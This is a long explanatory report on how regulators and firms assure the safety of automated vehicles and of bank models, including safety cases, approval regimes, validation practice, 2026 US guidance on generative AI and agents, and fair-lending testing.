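The EU adopted its own type-approval rules for automated driving systems in 2022. They cover much the same ground as the later UN rules: the maker's safety management, the traffic scenarios its safety concept must handle, the validity of its virtual tests, and the data it must report from vehicles in use. As first adopted, the rules allowed approval only in small series, which for passenger cars meant 1,500 vehicles of each type a year across the EU. For a time, then, the American exemption allowed more vehicles, with Zoox's 2,500, than the standard European route. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans to lift the limit, starting with automated parking systems. Member states also keep control of their roads. Germany, for instance, requires regional approval of the area where a driverless vehicle will run, and a technical supervisor who can intervene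 remotely.

In addition to type approval, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to be satisfied that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The Act ties its safety principles to the standard of "careful and competent" human drivers. A named company, the authorised self-driving entity, is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. A service with nobody in charge inside the vehicle needs a licensed operator, and a taxi-like service needs a permit, issued only with the local licensing authority's consent.

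Most of this depends on detailed regulations, and the government aims to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. It chose to start permits for pilot passenger services earlier, from spring 2026. The Act's protection from prosecution applies only to authorised vehicles, so it has no effect until the authorisation scheme is running.

China also requires official permission, and has so far given it model by model. In December 2025 its industry ministry allowed two Level 3 cars onto specified roads, one at up to 50 km/h and the other at up to 80 km/h. A mandatory national safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 was going through approval in July 2026, according to *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026). China's representative had told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.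 A maker might therefore be able to reuse much of its UN evidence in China, but would still need separate approval.

### For and against self-certification

The usual argument for the American model is that it is faster. Waymo can add a conventional car with new driving software to its fleet without waiting for a federal decision, while Zoox spent eleven months obtaining permission to omit parts such as wipers and a brake pedal. If automated cars crash less than human drivers, each month of delay means more deaths. But advance approval does not always keep fleets small. Chinese companies need official permission for their robotaxis, yet private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States together more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency findings cited by the Straits Times.

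Another argument is that a company certifying its own product cannot tell a jury that the government approved it. Under US law, complying with a vehicle safety standard also does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. In medicine, by contrast, approval can shield the maker even when the regulator missed the fault. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that FDA's pre-market approval of a high-risk device blocks many state-law claims for damages. A legislature can prevent this by writing a liability rule that disregards approval, as Congress did for vehicle standards.

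Liability also works only after someone has been hurt. The main weakness of self-certification for robotaxis is that it does not cover driving. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service in 2026 after cars drove through construction zones at speed, and its vehicles repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Both situations are common enough that a competent examiner would have tested for them, but no federal examiner was required to, and the faults emerged on public roads.

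An approval authority might have missed them too. Under the UN rules it relies largely on the maker's own scenarios, simulations and road trials, and it has far less experience of automated driving than the maker. Mutual recognition adds another risk, because a maker can apply in whichever country it expects to be easiest, and the other countries then have to accept the certificate. Still, type approval requires the maker to explain why it thinks the car is safe, and lets someone outside the company reject that explanation before the car carries passengers. US federal law requires neither the explanation nor the outside review for a car with a steering wheel and pedals.

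## Building and judging a safety case for automated driving

Under the new UN rules, a manufacturer must give its explanation as a safety case. This consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A claim is a statement about the car that could turn out to be false. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two.

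### One claim about pedestrians at night

Nobody can test a developer's claim that its car yields to pedestrians at night unless the claim specifies the car's speed, the lighting and what the pedestrian does. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) supplies some of this detail. It requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The clause does not mention darkness, so the developer would have to specify the lighting and weather in which the car may drive.

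The developer then breaks the claim into smaller ones and looks for evidence for each. A good safety case also records what could prove each claim wrong:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect the pedestrian early enough | Track tests after dark with dummies in light and dark clothing | Glare on a wet road, or a dirty sensor |
| The software expects the person to enter the road | Recorded night-time encounters, replayed in simulation | A person crossing far from any marked crossing |
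| The car stops in time | Braking tests and simulations at many speeds | A simulator that assumes too much grip |
| The car stays safe if a sensor fails | Tests in which engineers disable sensors | A fault that the car's self-check misses |

"Early enough" needs a number too. For people and vehicles that enter the car's path, the EU regulation assumes that an ordinary automated car takes 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking and 0.3 seconds to reach a deceleration of 6 m/s². The stopping distance d from a speed v is then approximately:

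d = v × (0.1 + 0.3/2) + v² / (2 × 6)

At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, this gives 27 metres. The first claim is therefore that the sensors recognise a pedestrian in dark clothing from at least 27 metres away, which engineers can test on a track.

A reviewer can accept all the evidence and still reject the argument. The four smaller claims may miss a situation, such as a person lying in the road. There may also be too few tests. If the car passes 600 staged crossings without a collision, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, at 95% confidence. That is far too high for a fleet that meets thousands of pedestrians every night.

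The second row of the table has a precedent in a March 2018 crash, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A reviewer could have found this gap by asking what the software assumed about pedestrians, whereas more test miles might not have revealed it.

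### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories. It requires a developer to write a safety case and lists topics and hazards that the case must address. The topics include autonomy functions, testing, safety culture and tool qualification (Mudunuri, 2026, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*). Qualifying a tool means showing that its results can be trusted, which is very important when much of the evidence comes from a simulator.

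UL 4600 leaves the choice of technology, tests and acceptable risk to the developer. It sets no minimum number of test miles and no maximum crash rate, so two companies can follow the standard and release cars with quite different risks. It requires an independent assessment, but the assessor can work for the developer if they are sufficiently separate from the people who built the system.

Mudunuri recommends using UL 4600 with ISO 5083, an international document on the design and testing of automated driving systems. ISO 5083 adds risk criteria and validation metrics. Under it, a safety case proves acceptable safety only for particular features in a particular environment, so a case for motorway driving in Arizona would need new evidence to cover city driving in Boston.

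In the United States, NHTSA lists a safety case as a possible chapter in its updated voluntary guidance, GlobalAutoRegs notes.

### The careful and competent driver

A safety case needs a top-level claim that the car is safe enough, and regulators usually define "safe enough" by comparison with a human driver. The UN rules use a competent and careful driver as the standard, according to Inside Global Tech. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because average crash rates include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers.

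One solution is to write down how a careful driver would react and simulate the result. UN Regulation 157 does this for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its motorway lane. Where the regulation has no specific rule for avoiding a collision, the system must limit the risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could, in the text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research service. One of the regulation's two driver models gives values for a car cutting in ahead:

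| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Judging that the other car is a risk | 0.4 seconds |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 seconds |
| Time to reach full braking | 0.6 seconds |
| Full braking | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |

If the car is closing on the other vehicle at 40 km/h, the gap shrinks by almost 13 metres before the model driver brakes, and by about 24 metres in total before the speeds match. The model driver therefore avoids a crash if the gap is 30 metres, so the automated system must avoid it as well. If the gap is only 20 metres, the model driver crashes, and the regulation treats the collision as unpreventable. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, explains that the models are used to separate preventable from unpreventable collisions in three types of motorway event.

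The numbers make the test repeatable, but they may not describe a careful driver. In simulations of 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in, both models behaved rather differently from the human drivers, and one generally braked later. A manufacturer could therefore meet the benchmark with a system that reacts more slowly than ordinary drivers did in the same situations. The models also don't cover pedestrians at a junction. Regulation 157 initially covered speeds only up to 60 km/h, according to MarkLines, an automotive information service, and was never meant for robotaxis in cities.

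The 2026 rules do not make such a model compulsory. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the competent and careful driver as a "general concept" and says manufacturers should explain how they apply it. They may use a reference driver, an analysis of driving behaviour or both, with no option presumed better. This flexibility makes sense for products as different as a motorway lorry and a parking system. It also lets a manufacturer choose the comparison that suits its product, so the authority has to examine the choice of benchmark as closely as the result.

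Britain faces the same problem with its own "careful and competent" standard. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the government has asked how to define and assess careful driving, and whether to set the standard at equivalence with a careful and competent driver. The safety principles must also aim for automated vehicles to improve road safety overall, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains. This is a separate aim because a robotaxi that drives safely could still make the roads less safe by drawing passengers away from buses and adding traffic.

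### What counts as unreasonable risk

The UN rules ban "unreasonable risk", but applying the ban also requires a benchmark. In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2023) use "acceptable", "tolerable" and "reasonable" as synonyms, and say that the acceptance criteria define which risks are unreasonable. A developer that chooses its own criteria therefore also chooses what "unreasonable risk" means, unless a regulator objects.

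The EU regulation of 2022 does define it, as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition uses human driving in general as the benchmark, but the regulation's instructions to manufacturers on setting acceptance criteria mention data on "competently and carefully driven" vehicles, along with accident data and the state of the technology. A car could be safer than the average human driver but less safe than a careful one, and the regulation doesn't specify which comparison should prevail.

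An overall figure can also hide a transfer of risk. Suppose a robotaxi fleet halves deaths among car occupants but kills more cyclists than human drivers did. Total deaths might fall, but cyclists would have good reason to call their risk unreasonable. Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, and the lawyer William Widen have argued against relying on net risk for similar reasons.

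### How many miles it takes to prove the EU figure

The EU regulation contains one numerical target for deaths, in a footnote. A rate of 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, "could be considered" for bringing automated vehicles to market. The European Commission based this figure on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and calls it indicative. Manufacturers may use other metrics if they can show that these lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March but did not change the footnote.

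Comparing this figure with human drivers' death rates per mile requires assuming an average speed. At 30 mph, ten million hours of driving covers 300 million miles, so the EU target of one death in that time equals 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles. That is roughly a quarter of the American rate, which NHTSA estimates was about 1.2 in 2024, and two thirds of the British rate of about 0.5. A robotaxi that averages 15 mph in city traffic could meet the target with twice as many deaths per mile, which is more than the British average.

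These comparisons are rough because national averages include fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal. A fair benchmark for a city robotaxi would come from human driving on the same streets.

The number of miles needed to demonstrate such a rate follows from the rule of three. If the probability of a fatal crash is p per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−pn</sup> when p is small. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than p, a tester needs enough miles for that probability to fall to 5%. This happens when pn is about 3, so n = 3/p:

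| Target | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| EU figure at 15 mph | 0.67 | 450 million |
| EU figure at 30 mph | 0.33 | 900 million |
| EU figure at 60 mph | 0.17 | 1.8 billion |
| Average US driver, 2024 | 1.2 | 250 million |

For simplicity, the table treats each fatal crash as one death. The EU figure requires 30 million hours of driving, regardless of speed, which would take 100 test cars 34 years of running day and night.

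Even that understates the difficulty, because a car that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of getting through the test without a death. To have an 80% chance of passing, a car would need a true death rate about 13 times lower than the target. A tester could allow some deaths and use a different statistical rule, but would then need even more miles. When the developer changes the software, the old miles count only to the extent that the new version drives the same way.

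Companies therefore cannot prove the EU figure by test driving before launch. They have to argue from more frequent events, such as minor collisions and near misses, and from simulations of dangerous situations. Both kinds of evidence require further assumptions. Fewer minor collisions do not guarantee fewer deaths, because a car could get better at parking while still misjudging motorcycles at speed. Direct evidence on deaths comes only from large fleets already in service.

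Automated valet parking is easier for authorities to assess. The amended EU rules limit the car to 30 km/h and require it to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. Under these rules, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria itself instead of judging criteria that the manufacturer proposes.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how it decides to release new driving software. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, all of them at Waymo, set out twelve criteria:

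| Criterion | What Waymo looks at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether the risk from each known hazard is within its target |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its tests, and the risk from those that do not |
| Collision avoidance | Performance against a model human driver when others cause the danger |
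| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stopping, slowing and stranding |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury |
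| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve remaining risks above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet, with power to suspend service |

The paper gives no numerical threshold for any of these criteria, and one contains the placeholder ">X%". Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of which metrics to use. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how to judge readiness. Other Waymo papers describe how the company sets some targets and present the model it uses in collision avoidance tests, which represents an unimpaired driver with eyes on the road. Readers can therefore examine parts of the method but cannot check whether a given release passed.

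Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets internally before each evaluation. Specialists who are responsible for the methods propose the targets, a steering committee of senior leaders reviews them, and a Safety Board approves them. The same three groups then handle the results, and the board makes the final decision.

The decision rule is much looser than the procedure for setting targets. No criterion automatically overrides the others, and the board combines them through what Favarò and colleagues call a "qualitative aggregation" of risk. They think no formula can yet add up such different risks. They are probably right, since a rate of awkward stops and the chance of a cyberattack have no obvious common unit. But a board that weighs everything together can explain away a poor result. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked whole deployments, so the board's discretion has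 at least sometimes favoured caution.

The board also decides how a release enters service. It can rule out driving in dense fog, introduce the software to part of the fleet first, limit total mileage, or send more cars to cities Waymo knows better. A mileage limit reduces the harm an undetected fault can do, though it doesn't make each mile safer. If a fault caused one serious crash per million miles, a fleet limited to 100,000 miles would have roughly a 10% chance of such a crash before the next review.

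### When the decision comes before the argument

A developer writes a safety case for a product it wants to sell, sometimes after announcing a launch date. Its engineers can look for evidence that the product is safe, stop when they have enough, and produce a well-organised document in which delay was never a possible conclusion.

A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe after decades of flying and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They left many hazards open or unclassified, and the independent adviser failed to stop them. Independent review therefore offers little protection if the reviewer shares the preparers' assumption that the system is safe.

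Waymo tries to limit this bias by having safety specialists write the case separately from the staff who develop and run the release methods. Another internal reviewer then checks the case. Favarò and colleagues say the separation helps find "epistemic defeaters", meaning reasons to doubt that a claim is true. The specialists and the reviewer still work for the company that wants to launch. For EU approval, an outside authority also reviews the manufacturer's argument, but it verifies it through "targeted spot checks and tests" rather than repeating all the work. Outside audits of developers can go further if the auditor has enough access.

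A review is more useful when the safety case explicitly lists counter-evidence as well as favourable results. In the pedestrian example, the developer would have to record that glare on a wet road might blind the cameras, then either show that the other sensors compensate or keep the car off wet roads at night. A reviewer can check that answer and ask about any obvious problem the developer left out.

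The best protection against a persuasive but wrong safety argument is to check its claims against later measurements. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are metrics with thresholds tied to particular claims. A developer might claim that its car will brake late for no more than one in 10,000 pedestrians after dark. If the fleet exceeds that rate, the claim is false, and the developer has to fix the software or restrict night driving, even if nobody has been hurt. Similarly, the EU regulation requires manufacturers that depart from its suggested scenario values to support their own assumptions with data from vehicles in use.

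*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar check, in which monitoring shows whether a vehicle is meeting the metrics behind its approval. Compliance with traffic rules is one of Waymo's twelve criteria, but the school-bus failures still happened. Because Waymo does not publish its targets, outsiders cannot tell whether the cars missed a target for school buses or Waymo had set the target too low.

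## Validating a model inside a bank

Banks, like Waymo, choose most of their own targets and keep the results private. The steps they follow are better known, because American supervisors have published descriptions of sound practice since 2011. Suppose a hypothetical bank with $80 billion in assets wants to replace the scorecard it uses for personal loans. The new model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within 12 months. It uses gradient boosting, a common machine-learning method that adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees.

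### Listing and rating the model

The bank first enters the model in its inventory, the list of models it is using or developing. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance describes a comprehensive inventory as common industry practice and leaves the contents to the bank. A useful entry lists the model's owner, purpose, data and connections to other models. If one model estimates applicants' incomes for both the personal-loan and credit-card models, an error in it can affect both portfolios. Effective challenge starts when someone outside the lending department compares the inventory with the software the bank runs.

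The bank then rates the model's materiality, which under the guidance depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business relies on its output. A bank may do little more than identify and monitor a model it considers immaterial. A model that decides on $6 billion of loans would get a high rating and a full review. The lending department would probably prefer a low rating so that it could launch the model sooner, so whoever checks the rating needs the power to raise it. The rating also reflects the bank's interests more than its customers'. A small loan product may be immaterial to the bank even if a refusal leaves an applicant with nowhere else to borrow.

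### Checking the design

A validator next reviews conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. In an old scorecard, the validator can read the weight on each input and check whether it makes economic sense. A model built from several hundred decision trees has no such list of weights. According to the guidance, evaluating the theory behind some models may be less practical than comparing them with other models or using interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction.

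Suppose these measures show that the model relies heavily on how often the bank telephoned a customer. The validator should ask when the bank made those calls. If many were collection calls to borrowers who had already fallen behind, the model has learned from information that won't be available when someone applies for a loan. Its test results would look excellent but be a poor guide to how well it works on new applicants. The validator might also build a much simpler model and ask the developers to justify the extra complexity if theirs barely beats it.

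If the bank had bought the model, the supplier might not hand over its code, data or method. The guidance still treats validation of bought models as important. A validator can run the bank's past applicants through the model and compare its estimates with what happened. This test measures accuracy but could miss a fault like the collection calls if the bank's old records contain the same calls.

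### Testing on later loans

Developers usually hold back a random sample of loans for testing. This out-of-sample test can catch a model that has memorised its training data, but the held-back loans come from the same years and economy as the training loans. An out-of-time test uses loans from a later period. A bank that trained its model on loans made from 2021 to 2023 could test it on 20,000 loans made in 2024, whose 12-month results were complete by the end of 2025.

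The bank needs the model to rank borrowers correctly and to predict the right number of defaults. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen one who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Agreement between predicted and actual defaults is called calibration. In this example, the bank set a pass mark for each:

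| Measure | Bank's pass mark | Result on 2024 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking (AUC) | At least 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Calibration | Actual defaults within 15% of forecast | 1,000 defaults against a forecast of 800 (25% more) |

The model ranks borrowers well enough but underestimates how many will default. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 55, and there were 200 more defaults than the model predicted. But a rise in unemployment affects many borrowers at once, so the excess might come from a worse economy rather than a design fault. Whatever the cause, if the bank loses $6,000 on each default, the extra defaults cost $1.2 million that it did not allow for in its prices.

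### Who can refuse approval

The bank could now reject the model, approve it with limits or send it back for recalibration. Raising every forecast by 25% would make the 2024 totals match, but the bank would then need newer loans to test the correction. The bank could also widen its tolerance to 30% and pass the model unchanged. The guidance refers to a bank's "established performance thresholds" but doesn't specify any or require the bank to set them before testing.

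The guidance does not specify who must approve a model. A bank's own policy usually gives the decision to a committee or to the head of model risk, and the validator advises. Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and standing, and standing is the hardest to judge from an organisation chart. If the head of lending can overrule the validator, the validator can criticise the calibration but cannot delay the launch. A record of models that the bank changed, postponed or refused because of validators' findings is better evidence of standing than the chart.

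If a bank urgently needs a model and starts using it before validation is complete, it should explain the model's limitations to the people who rely on it and add controls. For the personal-loan model, these might be a cap of $5,000 per loan and a weekly check on missed payments.

### Checking the model after launch

Once the model is in use, outcomes analysis compares its forecasts with what borrowers do. This matters more than the earlier tests for customers whom the old scorecard would have refused. The bank never lent to people like them, so neither the training data nor the out-of-time test shows how they repay. A cautious validator would ask for a small launch first and treat early missed payments as a warning rather than wait for a full year's results.

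Ongoing monitoring also looks for changes in who applies. Many lenders use the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each risk band today (a) with the share when developers built the model (e), and adds up the results over all bands:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose the shares of applicants in the low, medium and high-risk bands shift from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%. The population stability index is then about 0.06, which counts as stable under the common rule of thumb that anything below 0.1 does, even though the share of high-risk applicants has grown by half. Effective challenge of a monitoring plan includes questioning such conventions, for example by asking for a separate alarm on the riskiest band.

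If results drift too far from expectations, the bank can recalibrate or rebuild the model, or add an overlay, which is a manual adjustment to its output. Internal audit checks whether this whole process is rigorous, generally without repeating the validators' work.

### What changed between 2011 and 2026

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the earlier guidance, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress, and few people had the independence to question them. SR 11-7 made validation and effective challenge standard practice at large American banks.

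Its replacement, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13, keeps most of the steps but is less specific about who should do what and when:

| Question | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| How often should a bank review a model? | At least once a year | As often as its purpose, method and changes warrant |
| Who should validate it? | Generally people who did not build it, do not use it and have no stake in the result | Objective experts; the rigour of the review matters more than the bank's structure |
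| Who can stop its use? | Control staff should have authority to restrict it | Nobody named; challengers need the standing to "effect any change" |
| What if a bank departs from the guidance? | Supervisors generally expected banks to follow it | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The end of the annual review may save the most work. A large bank can have hundreds of models, and reviewing those that rarely change every year takes validators away from newer and riskier ones. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models every year.

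The promise of no criticism changed less in law than it seems to, because the agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 stating that guidance is not binding and that they would not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. American Banker's article points out that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act. But this finding concerned whether the agencies should have sent the guidance to Congress, which could then have voted to overturn it, and did not make the guidance enforceable. The bigger change is probably in examinations, where an examiner could once point to a missed annual review but must now explain why a particular gap is unsafe or breaks a law.

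### The OCC's framework for generative AI and agents

The April guidance left generative AI and agents to each bank's own judgement. On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework that helps its examiners assess them. The title of OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is the term that US federal documents now use for what they earlier called AI, following an executive order that appeared in the Federal Register on October 2. The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six pillars:

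| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if it goes wrong | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What prevents unsafe or unauthorised actions | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting |
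| Resilience | How the bank contains and recovers from a failure | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Whether the controls keep working | Testing; documentation; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear twice.

The OCC suggests scaling controls to the consequences of a failure and to how much the system can do without a person, rather than to its technical sophistication. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. When a language model summarises loan applications for an officer who also reads them, the officer has a chance to catch its mistakes. If the bank lets the same model approve loans of up to $5,000, the framework would support narrower permissions, more independent validation and a tested way to switch it off.

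The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the right level of involvement also depends on volume. An officer who must approve 300 summaries a day is unlikely to read them all closely, so formal approval may provide little protection. The firm also reports that the governance component includes "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates". This comes closer than the April guidance to stating that someone should be able to refuse, although the bank still decides who.

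Nearly everything in the framework is something a bank "may" or "could" do, and Morrison Foerster concludes that it creates no new expectations or enforceable standards. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks still tend to comply closely with guidance of this kind. A bank that knows which sixteen topics an examiner may raise has good reason to prepare an answer to each.

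### The state examiners' playbook

The OCC supervises national banks, but state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026), many of them small. On September 16, 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents state regulators, published its own AI resource for examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the resource contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

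The playbook therefore reaches many banks below the $30 billion size at which the federal guidance is most relevant. It also covers state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to the CSBS release carried by Targeted News Service. Bank model guidance does not apply to these companies.

A bank must know which models it has before it can validate them, and for smaller institutions this inventory may be the hardest step. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) says that examiners could ask even a bank that reports no AI for its lists of software and vendors, its approved tools and records of recent platform changes. A supplier may have added AI in a routine update, or employees may be using chatbots without permission.

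### Britain and the euro area

Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has applied five model-risk principles to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The principles cover model identification and classification, governance, model development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage from weak models. A bank must make a named senior manager responsible for its overall model-risk framework. The regulator also expects whoever approves a model to ensure that the bank acts on the validators' recommendations.

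The British definition of a model covers methods with qualitative outputs, such as text, so it can include a language model that summarises loan applications, which the American guidance leaves out. The British principles are supervisory expectations rather than detailed rules, and they leave performance thresholds to the bank too, but supervisors can question a particular person when a bank ignores its validators.

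The European Central Bank (ECB) has more direct power over some models, because EU law requires a bank to get permission before using an internal model to calculate capital for credit risk. In July 2025 the ECB added machine learning to its guide to internal models. It expects machine learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. A bank that replaced a readable scorecard with several hundred decision trees would have to show that the gain in accuracy was worth the loss of clarity. If it could not, the ECB could refuse permission or attach conditions.

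This power does not cover a model that a bank uses only to accept or reject applicants. In the United States, supervisors have a similar power over the credit models that the largest banks use to calculate capital requirements, but they would lose it under a proposal they made in March 2026.

### Flexibility and leverage

Supporters of the American approach argue that no single procedure suits both a model that prices a mortgage portfolio and one that sorts customer emails. The same model can also carry different risks at different banks. American Banker's article reports that the American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, welcomed the April guidance, saying it makes room for innovation. The article itself acknowledges that rules written for conventional statistics fitted language models poorly and slowed careful use of them. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle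 Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, wants lighter treatment for low-risk AI.

The article criticises the agencies for removing one framework for generative AI without supplying another. The OCC has since partly addressed this for national banks, but others object to examiners' loss of leverage over banks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, out of concern that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed for growing AI risks.

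The legal basis for acting against a bank has also narrowed. The April guidance lets supervisors act on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor model management. The *September 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026) from Ncontracts, a compliance software company, lists a new rule on such practices among the ways the OCC and FDIC have narrowed their supervisory standards. If examiners can neither rely on the guidance nor easily show that a practice is unsafe, they may have to wait until a weak model causes losses.

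Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is more hopeful. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators have been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed models and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. But a bank that gives a poor answer may face no consequence.

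Flexibility is much easier to justify in how banks test a model than in what happens when it fails. Supervisors could let each bank choose its tests and thresholds but require it to set the thresholds in advance, name someone who can refuse approval and explain any exception. The backtest for trading models already works much like this. Banks can build very different models, but supervisors judge them all by counting the days when losses exceed the model's estimate. Credit models would need more varied thresholds, because a normal default rate for credit cards would be alarming for mortgages.

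### What outsiders can see of banks' practice

The best public evidence on how financial firms check AI comes from surveys. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed about 120 UK firms, including insurers as well as banks. About four in five of the firms using AI applied some method of explaining its outputs. Yet 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% said they understood them completely. Much of the gap in understanding came from models that firms had bought from suppliers. Firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in materiality and 16% as high.

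The firms were describing themselves, and most had not yet deployed AI agents. The survey does not show whether an independent reviewer would have agreed with the ratings, or whether a validator's explanation from an interpretability tool ever changed a decision to approve a model.

In the United States, examiners can read a bank's validation reports, but the examiners' own findings are confidential by law. The public generally cannot learn which models a bank has rated immaterial, what pass marks it set, or whether it changed them after a test. No regulator publishes how many models validators reject as a share of the total, or how often management overrules the validators. A rejection rate would be hard to interpret alone, since a low one could mean good developers or timid validators. Outsiders could distinguish the two if they also had the default forecasts and actual defaults for approved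 models.

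## Testing credit and insurance decisions for discrimination

Validation mainly checks whether a model's forecasts are accurate, so lenders and insurers need separate tests for discrimination. US federal pressure to run these tests has weakened since 2025.

### Different treatment and unequal outcomes

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a legally protected characteristic, such as race or sex. A lender does this if it sets a higher cut-off for Black applicants, or deliberately uses their neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Disparate impact arises when a lender applies the same rule to everyone and one group does worse with no legitimate business justification (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Even a lender with a justification can lose a disparate impact case if another policy would have met the same need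 with less harm. Disparate impact matters especially for software, because a model can learn a pattern from past loans that nobody at the lender intended or noticed.

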